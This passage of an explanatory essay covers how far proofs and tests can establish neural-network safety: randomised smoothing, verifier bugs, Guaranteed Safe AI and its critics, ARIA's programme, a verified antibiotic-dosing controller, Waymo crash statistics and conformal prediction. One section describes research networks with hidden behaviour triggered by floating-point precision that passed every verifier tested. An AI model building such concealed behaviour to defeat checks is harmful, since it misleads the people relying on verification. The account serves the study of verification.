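Randomised smoothing does not analyse the network's units at all, so it works for networks of any size or design. Engineers add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy and return the most common label. The noise on each pixel comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, and p is more than one half, the combined system still answers "cat" for every picture within the distance

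R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates "cat" from "dog". If 10% of the noisy copies land on the dog side, the picture must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture 0.32 towards the boundary raises that share to 26%, and moving it the full 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. For any other arrangement in which 10% of the copies are "dogs", moving the picture the same distance raises the share by no more than this.

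Engineers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a sample. If 9,130 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the test-set bound from the first section shows, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 0.90. The bound's assumption about the source of the samples certainly holds, because the engineers generate the noise themselves.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in a picture. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 would allow one number to change by 0.64 if the rest stayed the same. If all 150,528 numbers in a VGG-16 picture changed equally, each could change by about 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Stronger noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it can also make the picture harder for the network to recognise. If σ doubles to 1 and p falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks to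 0.52.

The certificate also applies to the system that takes the vote. That system may be less accurate than the original network, which it has to run thousands of times per picture.

### When the proof itself is wrong

Mathematicians prove things about real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In single precision, a common format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 because the format has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision, the result is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and that order may vary from run to run when many processors share the work.

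Rounding errors can cause a verification program to give wrong results. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that soundness was therefore not guaranteed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search method that finds such errors in supposedly complete programs, even when the attacker can choose only the inputs, not the network.

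Szász and colleagues point out that a correct proof about the real-number network can still be false for the network people actually run. An attacker could exploit this by adding one more term to the toy network:

2 × ReLU(1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴))

In exact arithmetic this term is always 0, so the proof that y ≤ 0.6 still holds. In single precision it is 2, and y is at least 2 for every x in the region. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and none of the verification programs they tested detected it. Such behaviour requires deliberate sabotage, but ordinary rounding can also matter when a network's output is very close to the permitted limit.

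Verification programs have ordinary bugs as well. In the competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate, a new program, did so 955 times, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another program finds a counterexample.

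On the vision transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the competition's winner managed only 123. ACT may have found a better method, but it also had ten results marked wrong on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed the tasks for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so they warn that it may not expose programs that report false proofs. Other benchmarks check for false proofs directly by including hidden counterexamples or questions with known answers.

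A more general solution is for the program to produce a proof that other software can check, like the Lean proofs in mathematics. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a verifier that does this with Farkas certificates, which show that a set of inequalities has no solution. In the toy network, let r be the output of ReLU(x − 0.5). A counterexample with y of at least 0.6 would have to satisfy

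y − x + r ≤ 0

x − r ≤ 0.5

−y ≤ −0.6

The first line follows from the network's definition, the second holds because a ReLU's output is never less than its input, and the third follows from the assumed violation. Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists. For a large network, finding the right multiple of each inequality may take hours, but checking the sum in exact arithmetic is simple.

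Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require such proofs. The proofs would catch mistakes in the search, but they would still be about a network that computes with exact real numbers. To cover the network as it runs on a computer, the specification would have to include the computer's arithmetic, or the network would have to run in a whole-number format with known rounding errors.

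### What is possible for transformers

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k are two such quantities, each between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. When q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, but a program that uses only q as the upper bound has to allow for a product of 1. Using both bounds gives a tighter limit, but the number of combinations then grows exponentially through the network.

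Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get round this by rewriting the smaller of the two bounds as q − ReLU(q − k), so that programs can use their existing methods for ReLUs. They tested this on 1,400 tasks involving ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small language model. On most tasks, the results were more precise than those of the previous best method. The specifications allow small changes to the numbers that represent a word, which can cover replacing it with a close synonym. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

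The vision transformers in the competition were also simplified, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Engineers can use randomised smoothing on image classifiers built from much larger transformers, but it gives only a statistical guarantee within a small radius.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closer to how people use chatbots. One of them must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The specifications cover every list in a box drawn around reworded versions of a sentence. The winner settled all 1,080 tasks for this classifier and another that handles medical questions, and found a counterexample in 662 of them. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. A rewording outside the box has no guarantee,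 and nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers.

Exact solvers and bound propagation are not yet practical for whole large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these methods apply only to small networks so far, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of which texts have the same meaning. Without one, engineers can't specify "every way of asking this question" as an input region.

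The output condition would need to change too. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its softmax probabilities, which are never exactly zero. Unless something else restricts the choice of words, every text is possible, so no proof could show that the model will never write a particular sentence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead seeks a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of unsafe output.

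## Can a proof cover the open world?

The specification for a collision-avoidance network lists a range for each of its five inputs. Nobody can write a similar specification for a network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images, because nobody has a formula for "every image containing a pedestrian". Without that formula, no verification program, however fast, can prove that the network detects every pedestrian.

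Engineers can instead write a rule for the whole car, such as "never come within a metre of a pedestrian while moving". This rule is easy to express in mathematics because it concerns only positions and speeds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety at this level can have a formal definition even when correct object detection has none. But the car chooses its speed from camera images, so a proof that it obeys the rule needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how pedestrians move, how they look to the camera and how the car brakes. If the world model is wrong, the car can hit someone even if the proof is valid.

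### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building "guaranteed safe" AI from three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification, or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. The world model should cover every effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for more than can happen.

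The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
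| Specification (0 to 7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered.

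They don't require the world model to be perfect. Suppose it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier has proved that the AI obeys a rule for n steps in the model. The probability that the AI obeys the rule in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a step is one second of driving and ε is one in 10,000, the bound for an hour is 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 70%. A bound of 99.9% would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 3.6 million seconds, or six weeks of continuous driving.

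Engineers have to estimate ε by comparing the model with observations, because the proof doesn't supply it. The estimate holds only while conditions stay like those they observed. The test-set bound from the first section depends on the same assumption, so including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee does not remove the problem of distribution shift.

### Proof against a capable adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can protect people from AI systems more capable than humans. They expect a sufficiently capable adversary to find the weaknesses in any system that nobody can prove safe. But no adversary, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible or produce a valid proof of a false statement. Checking a proof takes little computation, so people could accept one from an AI they don't trust.

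Under their plan, neural networks would discover useful methods, AI systems would rewrite these methods as ordinary programs, and each program would come with a proof that it meets its specification. They would not try to prove things about large networks themselves, whose inner workings they consider too messy. Secure hardware would check the proof before running the program. For example, a graphics processor would run only certified code, and a DNA synthesis machine would operate only with a proof of safety.

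The Go experiments support part of this argument, because newly trained attackers kept beating programs that could withstand earlier ones. A proof would hold against new attackers too, but an adversary can attack something the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and suggest extending the proofs to chips and sensors, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Each extension, however, needs a model of another physical device.

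### Missing rules and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs would concern a severely simplified picture of the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could deduce what an AI's actions will do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the software.

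Dickson adds that even complete rules would not be enough, because a prediction also needs detailed measurements of the initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They write that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only from observation.

The defenders reply that a proof can use limits instead of exact predictions. For example, a model might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. This is called sound overapproximation: the model includes everything that can really happen, and probably some things that can't, so anything a verifier proves about all the included possibilities is also true of the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour this way. If a model allows for pedestrians walking in any direction at up to 3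 metres per second, someone 12 metres from the car's path can't reach it in less than four seconds, whatever they intend. But someone standing at the kerb could always step out, so a car that relied on this model might never move on a busy street.

This reply largely answers the objection about measurements, since a range of possible values can replace an exact one. It answers the objection about missing rules less well, because somebody still has to know that the range includes everything that can happen. A limit of 3 metres per second excludes a child on a skateboard, and if the engineers did not think of skateboards, they won't learn of the omission from the proof. In the defenders' own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximated the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot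 to play well, but it had no certified limit on its error.

Approximate models can still make engineering much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for using models but weaker evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because most bridges have to withstand traffic and weather, not an intelligent opponent looking for cases where the engineers' model is wrong.

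Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. The defenders answer that short guarantees can be useful if engineers verify the system again before each one runs out. In the driving example, though, the probabilities for 60 one-minute guarantees multiply to the same 70% for the hour. Renewing the guarantee improves on that only if the car uses each minute's observations to notice that its model is going wrong, and can then do something safer.

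### What to prove about a piece of DNA

People worry that someone will use a DNA synthesis machine, which builds DNA to order, to make a dangerous virus designed by AI. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, an AI that designs biological molecules would release only designs provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, responded in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body does.

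*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a narrower condition, that a given virus cannot enter human cells. A program would pair each protein that the virus's DNA codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each simulation would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, for example, would require 30,000 of these small simulations instead of one simulation of an entire body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover DNA that lets bacteria produce a poison. The defenders acknowledge that the wider screening system they would build on this check is beyond current capabilities.

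Dalrymple and colleagues mention a still narrower condition, that a machine cannot synthesise certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, engineers mostly need to prove that the machine's software checks each order against the list and that nobody can bypass the check. The proof needs hardly any biology, but a new virus that isn't on the list would pass. As the condition gets easier to prove, it covers fewer unforeseen dangers.

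### Does a world model just move the difficulty?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof based on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the dangers directly and asking why each one would or would not occur. Another objection in the talk is that language models are far too large for verification programs to handle.

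Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid the problem of size by checking what an AI produces instead of its weights. If the AI proposes a program or a plan for running a power grid, the verifier can check the proposal without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Mathematicians already use Lean this way to check proofs. However, this doesn't help with a network that detects pedestrians, because checking its output requires knowing what is in the street.

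Advocates of using world models answer the main objection by saying that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are written down in a world model. They are right that testing depends on such assumptions too, and experts can criticise a written assumption more easily than one hidden in a training set. But a world model helps only if it is easier to check than the network. This may well be true for a power grid, because engineers understand grids, but a model of everything a car's camera might record would be about as hard to check as the network that processes the images.

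Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This suggests that such an AI could predict the world well, but not that people could read its model and confirm that it is accurate, as the higher levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale require.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not recommend it for problems that depend on what individual people do, or for chatbots, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several. The two sides still disagree about how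 many of the serious dangers lie in areas that people can model well. Defenders of the approach think securing infrastructure would remove many of the ways a hostile person or AI could do great damage, even if nobody ever proves a chatbot safe.

### A controller for an antibiotic

Proof is easier when the relevant part of the world is small. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can permanently damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's blood concentration of the drug, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

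The world model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the drug's concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it removes the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls, and the contributions of successive doses add up.

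The researchers first found a condition on single doses. The current concentration plus the new dose's peak must never exceed the safe limit. Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The concentration from a dose D then peaks at 0.774 × D/V after about 2.6 hours. If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 30, the new dose may add at most 10, which allows a dose of up to 10 × 50/0.774, or about 646 milligrams. Because the peak is proportional to the dose, the condition is simple enough for Marabou, a verification program for neural networks, to check over the whole range of permitted inputs.

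Sirman and colleagues then proved that a network which meets this condition keeps the concentration below the limit indefinitely. By the time a new dose is due, all the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only fall. The condition ensures that this concentration plus the new peak stays within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose. They wrote this part of the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Programs that simulate a network and its surroundings together usually can't give a guarantee without a time limit, because their approximation errors grow with each step.

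| Status | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Proved | The total concentration from the controller's doses never exceeds the limit, after any number of doses |
| Assumed about the patient | The body behaves like one container, with known and constant kₐ, kₑ and V. Each dose peaks before the next is due. The patient is 18 to 89 years old, weighs 50 to 100 kg, and has a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
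| Unproved, according to Sirman and colleagues | That Marabou has no bugs, that its result reaches Rocq correctly, and that the network treats patients well |

The assumption of constant rates matters most when a patient's condition changes. If there is no drug in the blood, the largest permitted dose in the example is about 2,580 milligrams, which produces a peak concentration at the limit of 40. If the patient's kidneys fail and remove the drug at half the assumed rate, the same dose produces a peak of about 44. Both severe illness and vancomycin itself can affect the kidneys. Engineers could allow for this by checking the network with the lowest plausible kₑ and the smallest plausible V, which would be a sound overapproximation. The network would then have to give smaller doses, which might not cure a patient with healthy kidneys.

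The equation also describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem's total includes only the controller's own doses, so any drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is not included in later totals. A similar argument should work if the network receives the full measured concentration each time, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

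A bug in Marabou could also invalidate the whole proof, because Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it. The errors in the 2026 verification competition show that this is a realistic concern. The safety theorem also doesn't guarantee that patients are treated well, since a network that never gave a meaningful dose would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate its treatment decisions, because they wanted to show only that a trained network could meet the condition.

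### The turn to software

Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of the researchers behind *Vancomycert*, also co-leads a project listed in *Funded projects* from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" built from a world model, a specification and a verifier would check the AI's outputs before anyone acted on them. ARIA hoped that successful examples would help build agreement to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

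The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped choosing a team for an £18 million machine-learning project because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that most of the abilities the project was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. By May 2026, when programme director Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely.

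Software is a better subject for proof because the world model can be small. It has to describe what the processor does and what an attacker can do, but not how a street looks in the rain. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

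ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, so the change does not prove the critics right. But the cancelled phase would have tested the claim that critics doubt most, that people can model physical systems well enough for a guarantee to be worth having. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so someone else may have to run that test.

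AI systems that write proofs have changed which part of the work is hardest. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing a program that meets its specification and proving that it does. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, as recent results in mathematics show. Ammann expects that as proofs become plentiful, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Dickson similarly predicted that AI would help with proving, but thought many of the greatest difficulties lay in modelling and specification.

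AI may also help with the world model and the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes assistants that would suggest changes to the model and look for surprising consequences of the specification, while people kept control of both. An assistant might have asked about the skateboard, but it can't deduce how fast a patient's kidneys will work next week. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, and a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. Dickson asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them, and Ammann lists this problem as unsolved.

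In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was inviting teams to build security-critical software with computer-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise take too much work. Each team will have to state what it assumes attackers can do, and a separate group will try to break the finished software. That group can try attacks that the assumptions exclude, and a correct proof gives no protection against those.

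## How much can testing show?

Engineers can test a whole car on real streets without first writing a world model. If a child on a skateboard turns up, the test covers that case even if no one anticipated it. Testing can therefore reveal dangers that a specification leaves out. But rare dangers seldom appear in tests, so showing that a serious failure almost never happens can take more trials than anyone can run.

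### A record without failures

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

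By the rule of three, a classifier that gets all 10,000 fresh test pictures right has, with 95% confidence, a true error of at most about 0.03%. This is much tighter than the 1.2% limit from the general test-set bound. Both limits assume that the trials are independent and come from the same source as the inputs in use.

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), aviation standards allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most once per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running at the same time would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such rates for life-critical software, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year.

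Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running another s hours without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of lasting another 10,000. Its chance of lasting the next ten hours is 99.9%, so testing gives good support to claims about periods much shorter than the test.

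Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same fleet. The random scatter in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative margin at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x, and a margin of 0.2 requires 96 deaths. Safer cars would need even more miles because they cause fewer deaths per mile.

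Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's project, which later became Waymo, took about six years to reach 1.3 million miles in which its cars had driven themselves. By June 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars were driving more than four million miles a week. But those miles come from a service that is already open to the public.

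### Waymo's 271 million miles

The June update reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
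| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |

Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and rounded differences. The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human figures as exact. In the first row, just two additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. In Atlanta the reduction is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes there, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

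The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive, because crash risk varies from street to street. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that the commercial launch in San Francisco moved the cars into busier areas, where the expected crash rate was over 30% above the county average. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human count to compensate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% below the human benchmark.

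The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison of automated cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had to file about crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Then they judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

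Their judgement of what people would report is subjective, but they reached a similar result to Waymo using a different method. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, where the overall crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers'. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries but not the reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

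Critics object to both the data and the benchmark. Quartz reports that analysts have pointed to the small number of serious crashes and the cars' restriction to city streets mapped in advance. Much of the research also comes from Waymo or its partners. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe.

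A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars instead, and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects that finding. Waymo's published mileage includes none in New York, so the comparison relies on driving in other cities, and three serious crashes are too few to show small differences between fleets.

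These figures don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Scanlon and colleagues put the 2024 US death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers Kalra and Paddock's requirement to 250 million miles. Waymo has driven further than that, but the rule of three applies only if nobody died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

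Simulation can provide some evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations could not include mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

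### Few crashes, strange failures

Waymo's crash figures leave out most of the incidents behind its recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes, which partly explains why its crash record may seem at odds with those recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance is not counted unless it crashes. Both comparisons also exclude freeways.

A strange failure that can injure someone may still hardly affect the average. Suppose a car meets some awkward situation once every 100,000 miles, mishandles it half the time, and injures someone in one of every 1,000 failures. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's fleet would meet the situation about 2,700 times and mishandle it about 1,350 times, but cause only one or two injury crashes. Waymo had 183 injury crashes in total, so the overall figures would not reveal the 50% failure rate in that situation.

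The average crash rate can also fall a long way while new kinds of failure appear. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. A driverless car is never drunk, so it avoids many common crashes even if it makes mistakes that no sober person would. So a low crash rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars are usually safe on the streets where they drive, but we can infer little from it about what they will do in a particular rare situation.

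### How many surprises are left?

A record of past surprises can provide an estimate of how often new kinds will appear. Suppose engineers have sorted 10,000 unusual events into kinds, and 120 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events)

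Of the 10,000 events, 120 were the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. To see why, imagine that one of the 10,000 events, picked at random, had happened last. It would have been new only if it was one of those 120. If the next event comes from the same source, its chance of being new should be about the same.

The estimate depends on how people define a kind of event. If "cones across a lane" is one kind, it may have occurred fifty times. If engineers also record the spacing of the cones, the light and the weather, many of those fifty events become the only ones of their kind, and the estimate rises. Wu's account of the Go attacks suggests that the finer division may be necessary, since a network can handle one ring of stones and fail on another that looks much the same to a person. The estimate also doesn't measure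 how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it no longer applies when the company opens in a new city.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that rare events may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of all surprises comes from very many kinds that are each extremely rare. A car could meet a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 miles because there are 100 kinds, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, or because there are a million kinds, each occurring once every billion miles. In either case, the car would meet about 1,000 surprises in a million miles of testing.

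If engineers then fix every kind they have seen, they eliminate practically all the danger in the first world but only about 0.1% of it in the second. They can't tell which world they are in from the number of surprises, but they can from the Good-Turing estimate. In the first world, each kind has occurred about ten times and almost none has occurred only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, nearly every surprise has been the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%.

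Halving the danger in the second world would take about 693 million miles, more than three years of driving at Waymo's weekly rate in June. So a large fleet can reduce the danger from a heavy tail, but only if each fix works the first time and breaks nothing else.

### Conformal prediction

If engineers can't show that a network's single best answer is nearly always right, they can have it return a list of answers that usually includes the right one. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that holds for any network design.

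Suppose the engineers want lists that include the right label 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled pictures not used in training and record the probability the network gives to the right label for each. The tenth lowest of these probabilities is 20%. From then on, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives a new picture 95% for "cat", the list is just "cat". If it gives 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the list includes both.

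The guarantee requires the 99 pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. When it holds, the new picture's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The list leaves out the right label only if that number falls in the lowest ten places, which happens 10% of the time.

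This is an average over all pictures, so the lists could still be wrong for every hairless cat. A picture of an aeroplane is not exchangeable with the owners' photographs, and its list might be just "cat", with no sign that anything is wrong.

Coverage, the share of lists that include the right label, falls gradually if only some of the inputs change. Suppose coverage starts at 90%, then a tenth of the uploads become cartoons, and the lists include the right label for 40% of them. Coverage drops to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. If the lists were wrong for every cartoon, coverage would be 81%. If every upload came from a new source, coverage could fall as low as zero.

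Engineers can partly repair this. Under covariate shift, they can give more weight to the labelled pictures that resemble the new inputs, but they have to know how much more common each kind of picture has become, and they need some labelled examples of every kind. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the threshold as the right labels come in. The system makes future lists more inclusive by nine small steps after each list that leaves out the right label, and less inclusive by one step after each list that contains it. The threshold can't keep moving in one direction forever, so in the long run there must be about nine right lists for every wrong one, whatever the source of the inputs.

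That guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs. But someone has to supply the right answer for each input, and all the errors may come in the week when the cartoons arrive, so the guarantee is useful only in low-stakes settings.

### Certifying a system from samples

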